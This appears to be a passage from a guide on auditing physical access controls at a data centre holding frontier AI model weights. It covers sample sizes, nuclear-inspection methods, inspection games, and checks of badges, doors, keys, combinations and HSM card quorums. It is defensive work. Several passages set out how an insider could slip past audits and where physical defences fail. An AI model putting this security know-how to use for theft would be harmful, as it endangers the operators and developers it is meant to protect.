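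Chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

### What a clean sample rules out

The simpler formula also works backwards. If an assessor checks 25 door events and all are clean, how many of the rest could still be bad? The usual approach is to find the rate that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3%

Auditors then state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 11.3%. At the example site, a rate of 11.3% would mean about 22,600 bad events a year.

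To rule out a failure rate p with 95% confidence, the assessor needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) clean items, rounded up. That is 59 items for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean items gives the approximate rate they rule out, which is 12% for 25 items and 1% for 300.

The PCAOB uses nearly the same numbers in its example. With a tolerable exception rate of 5%, an auditor may accept a control after checking 60 items and finding no exceptions. By the formula, that result rules out a true rate above 4.9%. If the auditor found two exceptions among the 60, they would probably not accept the control, because the true rate could then be about 10%.

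Each exception weakens the conclusion, even in a large sample. In the AICPA table reproduced as McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, checking 300 items and finding no exceptions rules out an exception rate above 1.0%. That limit rises to 1.6% with one exception and 2.1% with two. Two of the firms in the FRC review let their auditors plan for one exception, but only if they check 40 items instead of 25. Both plans can rule out a true exception rate above about 9% at 90% confidence, so the extra 15 items only make up for the exception.

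An item the assessor cannot check should count against the site. Otherwise, an operator could improve its result by losing a form. The PCAOB ordinarily treats such items as exceptions, which matches NIST's rule on missing evidence.

These calculations don't depend on the size of the population. Sixty clean items rule out the same 4.9% rate of bad items whether they come from 4,000 visitor entries or 200,000 door events. But that rate would mean about 195 bad visits in the first case and about 9,700 bad events in the second. Population size therefore matters to someone looking for one thief, though not to someone looking for a rate.

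### One illicit entry among 200,000

Suppose that exactly one of the year's 200,000 door events is a thief's entry and that its record shows something wrong. A sample of 60 events has a 0.03% chance (60/200,000) of including it. A sample of 299, which would be enough to rule out a rate of 1%, has a 0.15% chance. To have a 95% chance of including it, the assessor has to check 190,000 events.

A thief who comes back several times is easier to catch, because finding any one of the visits is enough.

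| Chance of catching at least one | Sample needed for one illicit entry | Sample needed for ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100,000 | 13,400 |
| 90% | 180,000 | 41,100 |
| 95% | 190,000 | 51,800 |
| 99% | 198,000 | 73,800 |

Even with ten illicit entries, an auditor needs a sample hundreds of times larger than the usual one. There are fewer visitor records, but sampling them is not much more effective. If five of the 4,000 visitors went round the hall without an escort, a sample of 60 has about a 7% chance of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance requires about 1,800 records.

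### What to check in full

Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor can accept uncertainty when checking everything would cost too much compared with the harm of a wrong conclusion. Otherwise, the only alternative is to examine all of the data. The PCAOB considers this seldom necessary, which is surely right for financial accounts, but a hall that holds frontier weights will normally need the full examination.

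The table shows how often a plausible sample at the example site would include a single exception.

| Population | Size | Sample | Chance of including a single exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door events | 200,000 | 60 | 0.03% |
| Visitor entries | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Authorised people | 120 | 25 | 21% |
| Mechanical keys | 60 | 25 | 42% |
| Key custodians | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Doors | 5 | 2 | 40% |

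The assessor should check all six populations in full. The last four are easy to check, and there is no good reason to sample them. Checking the 4,000 visitor entries would take one person about five weeks at three minutes each, or less if the records are electronic. Only the door events are too numerous for a person to read, but software can compare each one with the dated access list.

The same goes for monthly controls. If the site skipped one of its 12 reviews of the access list, an assessor who asks for two will miss the gap five times out of six. Asking for all 12 takes perhaps an extra hour.

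Auditors learn more about doors by varying the badge than by repeating the same test, because a badge reader applies the same rule every time. Trying a valid badge, a cancelled one, an expired visitor's badge and one that is valid only elsewhere at each of the five doors takes 20 tests, and is more useful than presenting the same cancelled badge to one reader 60 times. A run of failed simulated intrusions is also limited evidence that a site is secure, since a few attempts are a very small sample of what a thief might try.

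The assessor should interview all eight key custodians and at least one guard from every shift, because practice may differ between day and night. Records cannot replace these interviews because they may not show behaviour such as that of the guard who let in people he recognised. The PCAOB notes that sampling generally does not apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence.

### When the assessor looks at the right record and misses it

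The formulas so far assume that an assessor recognises every exception they look at. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, drops this assumption. It separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it as defective. Detection requires both selection and identification. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) estimates the combined probability by simulating the same inspection many times and averaging the results.

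For an access audit, let m be the miss rate, the share of exceptions that the assessor examines but fails to recognise. The chance of catching at least one of D exceptions is then roughly:

1 − (1 − (n/N) × (1 − m))ᴰ

If the assessor misses 20% of the exceptions in a sample, the chance that the sample of 51,800 catches at least one of ten illicit entries falls from 95% to 90%. If there is only one exception, even a full check (n = N) finds it only 80% of the time. A full check reaches 95% only if the assessor misses no more than one exception in 20.

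The formula still overstates the assessor's chance of detecting a problem, because it assumes that each miss is independent of the others. If a thief puts the same convincing signature on ten forms, an assessor who checks all ten will probably either miss them all or catch them all.

If a forged record looks valid, m is 100% and even checking every record will not reveal the forgery. The same is true when a thief uses an approved colleague's badge, because the log shows an approved person at a permitted door. The PCAOB warns, in the version of its standard that applies until 15 December 2026, that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss an error. It also says that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible, which seems plausible for clerical errors but not for forgeries by a capable attacker.

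Some exceptions are missing from the records. An auditor cannot find unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones, so the PCAOB recommends sampling from a source that would include them, such as the payments a company made later. In a data hall, the assessor can start from logins at the server consoles and check whether each person had badged in. A login with no matching badge record suggests that the record is missing or that the person used someone else's badge.

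Assessors can also measure their own miss rate. A supervisor adds 20 false records to the pile, each with a known fault, and counts how many the team finds. If the team finds 16, the miss rate is about 20%. Even if the team finds all 20, the miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the earlier formula at 95% confidence. The result applies only to the kinds of fault the supervisor thought of.

### The formula nuclear inspectors use

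The IAEA has its own formula for how many containers an inspector should measure:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the number of containers, and β is the chance the agency will accept of missing the diversion. D is the smallest number of containers a state would have to empty to get the amount that worries the agency. The inspector finds D by dividing that amount by the average amount in a container and rounding up.

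If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms of material in each, and 8 kilograms is the amount of concern, a state would have to empty four containers to take that amount. For a 90% chance of selecting at least one of those four, the formula gives a sample of 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 88 containers.

This approximates the exact formula given earlier, under which a sample of 87 would be enough. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method needs zero to three fewer samples in all cases relevant to nuclear inspection. The approximation is easily accurate enough for an access audit, and it produced the figures above for ten illicit entries.

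The IAEA commonly works with detection levels of 20%, 50% and 90%. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency chose 90% to 95% for the most sensitive material because the benefit of further measurements diminishes quickly.

This reasoning depends on D being larger than one. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* describes the usual assumptions that all containers hold the same amount and that the state empties as few of them as possible. A thief of model weights, however, needs only one visit, because the whole 2.1 TB file fits on one drive. With D equal to one, the IAEA's formula becomes n = N × (1 − β), and a 95% chance of detection again requires checking 190,000 of the 200,000 events. Each extra percentage point requires checking another 2,000 events, however many the assessor has already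 checked, so there is no point of diminishing returns at which to stop.

Another assumption is that theft leaves a defect in the item the inspector measures, but copying a file leaves no defect. The assessor has to sample records about people instead, and those records may all be accurate even if someone has stolen the weights. For example, the door log would be correct if an approved engineer entered at an approved time and copied them.

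*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects often enough to notice missing material before a state could finish making it into a weapon. Stolen weights need no processing, so a thief with suitable hardware could run the model the same day. A yearly audit with a 95% chance of finding the theft might therefore find it 11 months after the thief could first run the model.

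The way inspectors combine two kinds of measurement carries over better. They take quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large removals from a few, and slow, precise measurements of a random sample to find small removals from many. At the example site, software could compare all 200,000 door events with the access list, while the assessor compares a random 299 with the video. If those 299 are clean, the assessor can rule out a rate above 1% for habits such as holding the door open for colleagues, but has almost no evidence about whether a single theft occurred.

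### Why an insider breaks the usual reasoning

The sample-size formulas remain valid against an insider if the draw is random and nobody alters the records, because a random draw gives every entry the same chance of selection, whatever anyone has planned. However, the auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion from a clean sample.

Ordinary errors, such as those caused by a tired guard or a confusing form, happen repeatedly, so a sample of 59 has a good chance of finding one, and a clean sample is evidence that the control works. But an insider needs the control to fail only once and can choose when. A control that works 99.99% of the time would satisfy a financial auditor, but at the example site it would fail 20 times a year.

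Insiders also learn how assessors choose what to check. The FRC distinguishes random selection, which uses a random number generator, from haphazard selection, in which auditors pick items without a fixed method while trying to avoid bias. Haphazard samples carry a greater risk of bias, and the FRC found several audits in which the team had picked haphazardly but recorded the selection as random. An insider can make a record hard to find, and an assessor who picks by eye may then skip it.

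The cause of an exception matters more than the number of exceptions. The PCAOB notes that a deliberate breach ordinarily calls for wider consideration than an error. At sites that hold model weights, a good rule would be that the assessor stops all sampling after a single deliberate exception and checks every record that the person involved could have accessed.

### Checking the riskiest records first

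Unusual entries deserve more attention than routine ones. Suppose 2,000 of the 200,000 door events are unusual because someone entered alone at night, came in during their last month of employment, or got through after several refusals. If a thief's entry has a 50% chance of being among them, checking all 2,000 closely gives a 50% chance of selecting it, compared with 1% for checking 2,000 events at random.

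The 50% is a guess, and nobody seems to have data to support a better figure. But targeting would match random selection even if the thief's entry had only a 1% chance of being in the unusual group, so targeting should be much more likely to find it unless the thief knows how the assessor chooses.

A careful insider who expects the assessor to study night entries might come at 11 in the morning instead, with a plausible work order. The assessor should therefore draw a random sample from the other 198,000 events too, and examine it just as closely. The random sample is also needed because targeted records are not representative, so a clean result for them cannot support a claim about the rest. The PCAOB likewise keeps items that an auditor checks in full separate from the sample.

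### Freezing the records before the draw

If the operator learns which 60 visitor forms the assessor wants before handing over the file, someone has time to add a missing approval. A receptionist might do this just to make the records look tidy. The assessor can prevent it by taking a complete copy of the records and noting its cryptographic hash before drawing the sample.

*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a stricter version for nuclear inspections. The operator of a fuel plant declares the contents of each item before knowing whether an inspection will follow, then keeps the items available for an agreed time so that inspectors can check the declaration against them.

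A data centre could do much the same. Each night, the operator would send the assessor the day's door log and visitor records, or at least cryptographic hashes of them, and would keep the video and any discarded drives for an agreed number of days. An insider would then have hours to alter a record, instead of the months a yearly audit would allow. Freezing the records does not help if they were false when first written.

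### Surprise visits

Some evidence exists only for a short time. The IAEA calculates the chance of finding it from how often inspectors look and how long it lasts. If a thief leaves a device in the hall for ten days, one visit on a random day of the year has a 2.7% chance of falling within that period. Twelve visits on independently chosen random days raise the chance of at least one doing so to 28%. Both figures assume that the assessor would find the device on any visit made while it is there.

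Announced visits are less likely to find the device, because the thief can remove it the evening before. The operator may object that surprise visits disrupt other tenants, so the contract should set the notice period. An hour's notice, given on arrival at reception, seems reasonable, while a week's notice would remove most of the benefit of surprise.

### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied how to use a limited number of inspections against someone who plans around them. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces a party that has a legal duty and an incentive to break it (von Stengel, 2014). Researchers have applied these games to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. According to Avenhaus (2004), the inspector's main aim is to deter the violation and, if that fails, to detect it with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

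A simple model gives the chance of detection needed to deter a thief. Let g be the thief's gain from a successful theft, c the thief's loss from being caught, and q the chance of being caught. If catching the thief also stops the theft, the thief's expected gain is (1 − q)g − qc, which is negative when q is greater than g/(g + c). The chance of being caught must therefore exceed 50% when the gain equals the loss, and 90% when the gain is nine times the loss.

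An audit after a theft does not recover the weights, so the thief keeps the gain, g, even if caught. If q is the chance of detection and c is the thief's loss from being caught, the thief expects g − qc, and deterrence requires q to be greater than g/c. If g exceeds c, even a perfect check of every record would not deter the theft. A technician who would lose a career and perhaps go to prison may well have more to lose than to gain, but an intelligence service that is willing to have an agent caught probably does not. Against that service, the audit has to help by finding weak controls before anyone uses them.

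In a classic game by Dresher, which von Stengel generalises, an inspector must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. Suppose an assessor may make one surprise visit in 12 months and uses it in March. Every insider who sees the visit knows there will be no more that year. In a talk described by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, von Stengel showed how an inspector can get the inspected party to act legally by committing to a randomised strategy, but only while inspections remain.

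An assessor can avoid running out of visits by drawing lots every week, with a one in ten chance of a visit. This gives about five visits a year on average, and staff cannot use a visit in one week to predict whether there will be another the next. The budget has to allow for some years with eight or nine visits and others with two.

The assessor can announce such a scheme instead of keeping it secret. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that an inspector can take the lead by announcing a strategy and committing to it. At the example site, the assessor could tell all 120 authorised people that it will closely check every night entry and a random share of the others, and that it may visit in any week. Only the results of the draws need to stay secret. The commitment must also be believable, so the developer should not be able to cancel a visit because the week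 is inconvenient.

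## Auditing entry to the building, the hall and the rack

The assessor now visits the site and follows the route a thief would take, through the fence, past reception, into the hall and up to a rack. All the tests on this route are open, meaning that the operator has agreed to them and the staff know about them. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe outer layers such as fences and controlled areas as ways to raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the protected zone. The assessor should judge those layers by that purpose, so a fence that takes ten seconds to climb can still be good enough if a guard sees the climber.

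### The fence and reception

NIST's PE-3 lets the site name the entry and exit points where it enforces its access rules, so the assessor walks the fence with that list and looks for gates that aren't on it. The assessor also examines the alarm log and the list of sensors out of service. The night guard is the best person to interview. The assessor can ask which alarms he ignores, because guards soon learn to silence a sensor that foxes set off every night. To test the fence, a colleague shakes it at agreed points while the assessor sits in the control room. The fence fails the test if the alarm sounds and nobody looks at the camera.

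The main control at reception is NIST's PE-8, which covers visitor records. The current revision added a duty to report anomalies in these records to named staff, according to Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces NIST's controls with notes. The assessor should ask the receptionist for the last anomaly they reported. If there were none in 4,000 visits, probably nobody is checking the records for anomalies.

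Each of the 4,000 entries should have an approval from the developer dated before the visit, the name of an escort and a time of departure. Suppose that 30 entries have no departure time and two name an escort who was on holiday that day. The visitors with no departure time probably forgot to sign out, but the site cannot show that they left. The two entries naming an absent escort are much more serious, because either the record is false or the visitor had no escort.

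The assessor should also count visits per person. A contractor who signs in as a visitor 90 times a year is in effect a member of staff who has not had the checks that the 120 authorised people had.

A hall that holds frontier weights has good reason to use both card readers and guards. The federal standard for US government identity cards states that looking at a card "provides little or no assurance of the cardholder's identity", as quoted in GSA OIG's *GSA Is Not Consistently Addressing Deficient Security Fixtures at GSA-Controlled Facilities* (2026), an audit by the inspector general of the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's main landlord. But a card reader can't detect whether someone is forcing the cardholder to open the door. For this reason, prison officials told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that a card alone should not open a prison door (*Federal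 Building Security*, 2018).

### Checking all 120 authorisations

Under PE-2, the site has to remove people from its approved list when they no longer need access. To check this, the assessor needs the developer's list, staff records from every employer involved, and a badge system export listing every badge that opens any of the five hall doors. The staff records should come from the personnel departments, not the managers who approved the access.

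The assessor compares the list with the export before looking at any individual. Suppose the list has 120 names but 123 badges open the hall. Two of the extra badges are spares that reception lends to staff who forget their own. An engineer reported the third lost in April, but the operator never cancelled it. An assessor who started from the names on the list would have missed all three badges.

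For each of the 120 people, the assessor then checks whether they still work for the same employer, whether someone with authority approved their access, and whether they still need it. Managers tend to say that everyone on their team needs access, so the date of a person's last entry is better evidence. The *PACS Assessment Toolkit* (2021), a draft self-assessment form from GSA's Office of Government-wide Policy, includes a question on whether a site's policy limits how long someone's access can go unused before the site removes it. Ninety days seems a reasonable limit for a data hall.

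| Result of the check | People |
|---|---|
| Still employed, approved and in need of access | 114 |
| Moved to another project but kept access | 3 |
| No approval on file | 2 |
| Left their employer in May | 1 |

The contractor who left in May can still enter the hall and no longer answers to an employer, even though six wrong authorisations out of 120 would be within a tolerable rate of 5%.

A random sample of 25 would find that contractor only 21% of the time. On average it would find about one of the six errors, and it would catch all six in roughly one audit in 20,000. The resulting estimate could be wrong, and the site would also correct only the one name in the report, leaving the other five errors in place. Checking all 120 people takes about ten hours at five minutes each.

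US government audits suggest that people who have left the organisation deserve the most attention. *DHS Did Not Always Promptly Revoke PIV Card Access*, an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), found that the department did not always cancel the identity cards of departing staff and contractors as its rules required. According to FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors*, the audit covered 137,375 people who left over four years. The department cancelled 51% of their cards within the 18 hours its plan called for and 22% late. It may never have cancelled the other 27%, or about 37,000 cards. DOE OIG (2021) reported the same kind of failure at the Department of Energy.

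The 27% is uncertain because some officials deliberately left the cancellation date blank. The Intercept (2022) quotes their explanation that filling it in made reports too large and slowed the system down. An assessor who finds a blank date should record an exception and look up the badge's current status in the badge system. These departments are far larger than a hall with 120 authorised people, so the example site should do much better than DHS did and have no late cancellations.

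### The hall doors and the racks

A badge that opens the building should not automatically open the hall. NIST has a separate control for this, PE-3(1), which requires authorisation for the area containing the system as well as for the building. Open Security Architecture lists it in the high baseline. The assessor lists everyone whose badge opens the hall, including anyone given access through a group setting such as "all facilities staff", and checks that the list matches the people approved to enter.

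This is where the assessor runs the badge tests described earlier, with valid, cancelled, expired and wrong-door badges. If the readers also need a PIN or a fingerprint, the Office of Government-wide Policy toolkit adds tests of a valid badge with the wrong PIN, and of a valid badge and PIN with someone else's finger. Many systems apply different rules at different times of day, such as requiring a PIN only at night. The assessor should repeat the tests in each mode, then ask who approved the weaker mode.

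PE-3 covers leaving as well as entering. Without readers on the inside of the doors, the records show who went in but not who was there at a given moment, so the operator can't reliably show that nobody was alone.

At the racks, the assessor examines the work orders, which should record who was to open which rack and why, and tries every handle to check that the racks are locked. Where the developer has only a caged area in a shared hall, the assessor also looks under the raised floor and above the ceiling tiles, because a cage that stops at the tiles is easy to climb over. The assessor also asks technicians how they manage a repair that needs ten trips to the rack. Many would understandably leave it unlocked between trips, but anyone else in the hall could then reach the drives.

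### SL5's entry rules as tests

The SL5 draft sorts staff into five vetting levels, with SenL-5 at the top. Its entry rules are strict enough that an auditor can turn them directly into tests.

| Rule for the protected zone | How to check it | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking double doors (a vestibule) at entries and exits | Hold one door open and try the other, then send two people through on one badge | Both doors open at once, or the sensor counts two people as one |
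| Two authorised people present at all times | Use entry and exit records to count the authorised people inside, minute by minute | Anyone inside with fewer than two authorised people present |
| Continuous escort for anyone without SenL-5, with all activities logged | Compare each visit with the escort's own badge records, and ask the escort what the visitor did | The escort left first, or cannot describe the work |
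| Alarm response within 5 minutes for material left open, or 15 if locked in approved containers | Trigger a sensor at several times of day and time the guards | Any response over the limit |

The two-person rule is the rule most likely to fail in practice, because people take breaks. If two engineers enter at 14:00 and one steps out from 14:20 to 14:26, the other has time to copy 360 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second, about a sixth of the example model. The assessor should also check who works with whom. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the people who jointly approve critical actions, to make collusion harder, and the same advice makes sense for pairs who enter a hall together.

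The rule also conflicts with vestibules that let through one person at a time, because the first of the pair is alone in the hall until the second arrives, and the last to leave is alone again. The site can let authorised pairs through together or allow a short gap, perhaps 30 seconds, but it should write down its choice before the audit. It also has to settle whether "at all times" means the hall may never be empty. The sensible reading is that the rule applies whenever someone is inside.

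Escorting visitors takes a lot of staff time. A vendor's technician does not count as an authorised person, so each visit needs two SenL-5 holders in the hall, one of them watching the visitor. If the example site's 4,000 visits lasted an hour each and did not overlap, they would take up 8,000 hours of SenL-5 holders' time a year, more than four full-time jobs. Staff under that pressure will be tempted to let one escort watch two technicians in different rows. Auditors can quickly check whether the rule is realistic by comparing the number of visits with the hours that escorts spent in the hall.

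Even staff at SenL-4, the second-highest level, need an escort. The assessor can test this by having one of them go to the door alone and present their badge. If the door opens, the site is relying on staff to follow the escort rule.

For the alarm rule, the site and the assessor have to agree how to measure response time, which should run from when the sensor triggers until a guard can see into the hall. Guards respond fastest to drills they expect, so the log of real alarms is better evidence. A site with a five-minute limit has failed if its guards answered 30 alarms in an average of three and a half minutes but took 11 minutes once, during a shift change, because an insider knows when the shifts change.

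A guard without SenL-5 vetting may not enter alone. Unless the site has SenL-5 guards on every shift, a guard may have to wait at the door for an escort while the thief works. Motion sensors inside the hall do little against an insider on a normal shift, because the site has to switch them off while people are working.

### Entrances that audits tend to miss

Suppose two of the example site's five hall doors are for staff, and the others are an emergency exit, a goods door and a door to the plant room with the cooling equipment. Most people never use the last three, and an assessor who follows the normal route will not see them. A better method is to walk all the way round the outside of the hall with the floor plan and account for every opening, including ducts. The SL5 draft requires openings for cooling, power and fire suppression to leave the enclosure intact.

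Fire rules generally require emergency exits to open from inside without a key, so the site depends on an alarm and a quick response. In an agreed test, the assessor pushes the door open, times the guards and checks that the log recorded the event. The assessor also needs to know what the other doors do in a fire or a power cut, because some locks fail open, to let people out, and others fail closed. If a fire alarm unlocks the hall from the outside, anyone who can set one off can get in. During a fire drill, the assessor should watch who guards the doors and whether staff badge in again afterwards or return as a group without badging.

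The SL5 draft's parameter for vestibules covers all entry and exit points, but the guidance beneath it mentions only entry points. Interlocking doors on a fire exit could trap people between them, so the site will probably need to agree an exception for fire exits with the fire authority and find another way to detect someone slipping in as others leave.

**Loading docks.** Under PE-16, the dock should have a record of every system component that enters or leaves. The assessor compares these records with the developer's purchase orders and repair tickets, by serial number and in both directions. A server on the dock log that nobody ordered could contain a planted device. If a repair ticket lists a drive that the dock has no record of leaving, the drive should still be in the building, and the assessor asks to see it. The assessor also asks dock staff what happens to a delivery that arrives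 at 18:00 on a Friday. If it sits unwatched until Monday, someone could tamper with it over the weekend.

When auditing plant rooms, the assessor should ask the engineers who change the filters how they get in, because they know the shortest way. Their route sometimes goes through a door that the security staff think is permanently shut. The assessor should check that door's entry records as well as its lock.

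Cleaners come at quiet hours and the guards know them, so they get little attention. Cleaning companies also change staff often. The assessor compares the company's rota with the badge records for the same nights. If the rota lists three cleaners but the log shows only one badge, either the other two were absent or they followed the first one in without using their badges.

**Construction crews.** Builders prop doors open, cut holes for cables and ask the site to switch off sensors that react to dust. The auditor examines the work permits and the list of disabled sensors, which should show when each sensor was tested after being switched back on. A typical failure is a sensor that stays off after the job has finished. Someone should also have inspected the walls after the work, including above the ceiling, where a cable hole may remain.

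### Vendors, neighbours and the shared building

A vendor's technician who comes to swap a failed server has a genuine reason to open a rack and handle drives. The assessor picks a completed job and traces its records from the ticket, through the approval and escort, to the serial numbers of the old and new parts. The escort needs enough technical knowledge to notice if the technician plugs a laptop into the wrong machine. The assessor also asks a few escorts to describe the last job they watched, to check whether they were paying attention.

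The assessor also needs to read the contracts behind these visits. HSToday's *OIG Finds Access Security Weaknesses at the Department of Transportation* describes an audit of contractors' badges at the US department, which found that contracting officials did not always include the required security clauses about badges. According to DOT OIG, just over 1,000 of the department's service contracts ended in the two years it reviewed, and each may have left badges to collect. The example site has far fewer contracts, so the assessor can read them all and ask to see the returned badges for each one that ended during the year.

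In a colocation building, the other tenants bring in their own visitors and contractors. A developer with its own hall usually still shares the corridors, loading dock and plant rooms with them. The operator will rarely let an assessor see another tenant's records, but it can export a list of all the badges that open a shared door, with names and employers removed. If 400 people can reach the corridor outside the plant room, the door from that corridor into the hall needs the same protection as the main entrance.

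GSA OIG found that some managers of shared government buildings were confused about who handled security. One said that GSA "never manages security in buildings", although GSA is responsible for installing and repairing the buildings' security fixtures. Another believed that the largest tenant handled security at his building, but GSA's records contradicted this. He had been in the job for more than three years and could not answer most of the auditors' questions. The tenants' committees often voted against paying for repairs.

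These buildings were mostly offices and courthouses, and a commercial operator whose customers pay for security has stronger reasons to do it well. But the assessor can still use the auditors' method of asking the building manager basic questions and comparing the answers with the contract.

### The badge system as a computer system

*Security Control Overlay of Special Publication 800-53 Revision 5* (2020), by a group of US officials called the PACS Modernization Working Group, sets out how to secure badge systems using NIST's controls. It warns that even products the government had tested and approved had been "misconfigured widely" by agencies.

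The working group cited GAO for this, but GAO's main figures show that agencies had not upgraded their badge systems, which is weaker evidence that they had set up the new ones wrongly. GSA officials told GAO that about 70 of some 340 buildings met the latest federal requirements for these systems, and the Environmental Protection Agency reported that none of its 72 did.

Route Fifty's *GAO* (2015) reported that nobody at DHS was assessing the cyber risk to access systems at nearly 9,000 federal sites, and GSA OIG (2017) found that GSA had no policy for securing the systems that issue building badges. All of this evidence is several years old and comes from government offices. Comparable audits of commercial data centres do not appear to be public, so nobody outside the industry can tell whether operators do better.

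**Administrators.** The assessor lists everyone who can change access rights or open a door from a screen, including the company that maintains the software. The working group recommends that logging in as an administrator should be at least as hard as getting through the most secure door the system controls. If the hall needs a card and a PIN but an administrator needs only a password, a thief will target the password. The system should also prevent administrators from granting more access than they are authorised to give. To test this, the assessor asks a reception clerk to try adding hall access to a test badge, which the system should refuse.

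The site should have a written baseline of its access control settings, covering software versions, the location of every reader and the checks each one makes. The assessor compares this baseline with every installed reader. Suppose the baseline requires a card and a PIN at every door, but the goods door accepts a card alone from 07:00 to 09:00 because drivers complained about queues. That setting may have been there for years, and none of the entries it allowed would look wrong in the log.

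The electronics that control the lock should be on the secure side of the door. An assessor can check this by following the cable from the reader. If it leads to a box above the ceiling of a public corridor, an intruder may be able to unlock the door from there.

**Loss of connection.** Door controllers usually keep working when they lose contact with the central server, using a stored list of valid badges. In an agreed test, the assessor disconnects a controller, has the operator cancel a test badge on the server, and presents the badge at the door. If the door opens, the assessor should find out how long the controller would keep accepting the badge. Under the federal rules that GAO describes, a system must confirm a card with its issuer every 18 hours or refuse entry. Copying the example model takes only 35 minutes, so the operator of a hall with weights should set a much shorter limit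 or post a guard as soon as the connection drops, though 18 hours may be fine for an office. When the controller is reconnected after the test, it should send the server all the records it stored.

The access control system should log every remote door opening, every change of settings and every action by an administrator, as well as ordinary entries and refusals. The simplest test is for the assessor to watch an operator open a hall door remotely, then check whether the log entry names that operator. An entry that shows only "admin" is an exception, since several people may share that account.

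Testing can leave a weakness in the system. The Office of Government-wide Policy toolkit tests whether the system refuses an expired card, but a well-configured system will not let anyone register one. The toolkit therefore allows the tester to relax the system's checks during registration and then restore them. Before leaving, the assessor should confirm that the operator has restored every setting, deleted the test badges and logged both changes.

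## Auditing the custody of keys, combinations and storage media

Staff at a data centre may use "key" to mean a metal key, a safe combination or a card that helps unlock a hardware security module (HSM), and some sites manage drives under the same procedure. An assessor should audit each of these separately because they fail in different ways. Someone can copy a metal key and return it the same afternoon. HSM cards are harder to copy, but one person may be able to collect enough of them to unlock the HSM. A drive may hold the weights, so a missing drive could mean that the weights have already been stolen.

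| | Metal keys and combinations | HSM cards and shares | Drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Number stamped on each key, names of everyone who knows each combination | Serial number, holder and storage place of each card | Serial number and rack position of each drive |
| Issue and return | Signature, time out, time back | Handover before a witness, with bag numbers | Signatures of both parties at each handover |
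| Storage | Locked key cabinet | Separate safes that no one person can open | Rack, or a locked bin for failed drives |
| After a loss or departure | Change the lock or combination | Issue a new set and destroy the old one | Investigate a loss as a possible theft of weights |
| Destruction | Destroy surplus keys and record their numbers | Destroy old cards before witnesses | Shred, with each serial number on the certificate |

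### Counting the 60 metal keys

NIST's PE-3 requires a site to keep an inventory of its keys. The site must also change the lock when a key goes missing, and consider changing it when a key holder leaves or moves to other work. For example, an assessor might take the operator's register of 15 door keys and the developer's register of 45 cabinet keys to the key cabinets and read the number stamped on each key.

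Of the 60 keys on the register, 42 are on their hooks, 17 are signed out and one is missing. The assessor asks to see the 17 signed-out keys the same day, before anyone can borrow a key to fill a gap. There is also an unmarked key on a hook, so someone who only counted the keys would have reached 60 and not noticed that one was missing. The assessor tries the unmarked key in every lock and finds that it opens the goods door.

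If a key goes missing, the developer has to change every lock it opens, which means all 40 if 40 cabinets share the same lock. Some manufacturers supply every cabinet with the same lock, so a key bought online may open them. The assessor can buy one and try it.

An auditor cannot tell from a key count, even an accurate one, whether someone has copied a key. A technician who borrows a key can have a duplicate cut in minutes, or photograph it and make a copy later. Once the technician returns the original, the count is the same as before.

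The assessor has to check how hard the keys are to copy. Some lock makers sell blanks for their keys only to approved locksmiths, who must see an authorisation card before cutting one. With the site's agreement, the assessor can take a key to three ordinary locksmiths and ask for a duplicate. The assessor should also check that invoices from the site's locksmith match the key register, and ask for an explanation if someone signed out a key for six hours to do a 20-minute job. For racks that hold weights, electronic locks that record each opening are better than metal keys, but many have a metal override key, which should also be on the register.

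### Combinations

People still know a combination after they leave, so an inventory of combinations lists the people who know each one. The assessor asks each person on the list who else knows the combination, then compares the date it was last changed with the dates on which people left or changed jobs. For example, if the developer last changed the combination of its office safe in February and someone who knew it moved to another team in June, the developer should have changed it again in June.

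The assessor also asks a safe controller to try the previous combination and the factory setting, neither of which should work. If the site keeps a written copy of the current combination for emergencies, it should be in a sealed bag in a different safe.

### How a quorum of cards unlocks an HSM

An HSM is usually too slow to decrypt terabytes of weights itself, so it uses a master key to decrypt working keys, which it passes to the servers. The custodians' cards control operations on the HSM, such as activating it, resetting it or copying its master key to another device.

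Under an m-of-n quorum, the HSM carries out a command only when at least m of the n custodians present their cards. Suppose that any three of the example site's eight custodians are enough. A related method, split knowledge, divides a secret so that nobody holds all of it. Cutting the key into pieces would be a poor way to do this. If a site cut a 256-bit key into four equal pieces, someone with three of them would have only 64 bits left to guess, which a state could do, and the site could lose the key by losing one piece.

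Secret sharing avoids both problems. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Let the secret be 7 and the line be:

y = 7 + 4x

The first custodian gets the point at x = 1, where y = 11, and the second gets the point at x = 2, where y = 15. Together they can draw the line and read off the secret, 7, at x = 0. One custodian alone has a single point, and a line through it can cross the y-axis at any height. To require three custodians, the site uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no hint of the secret's size.

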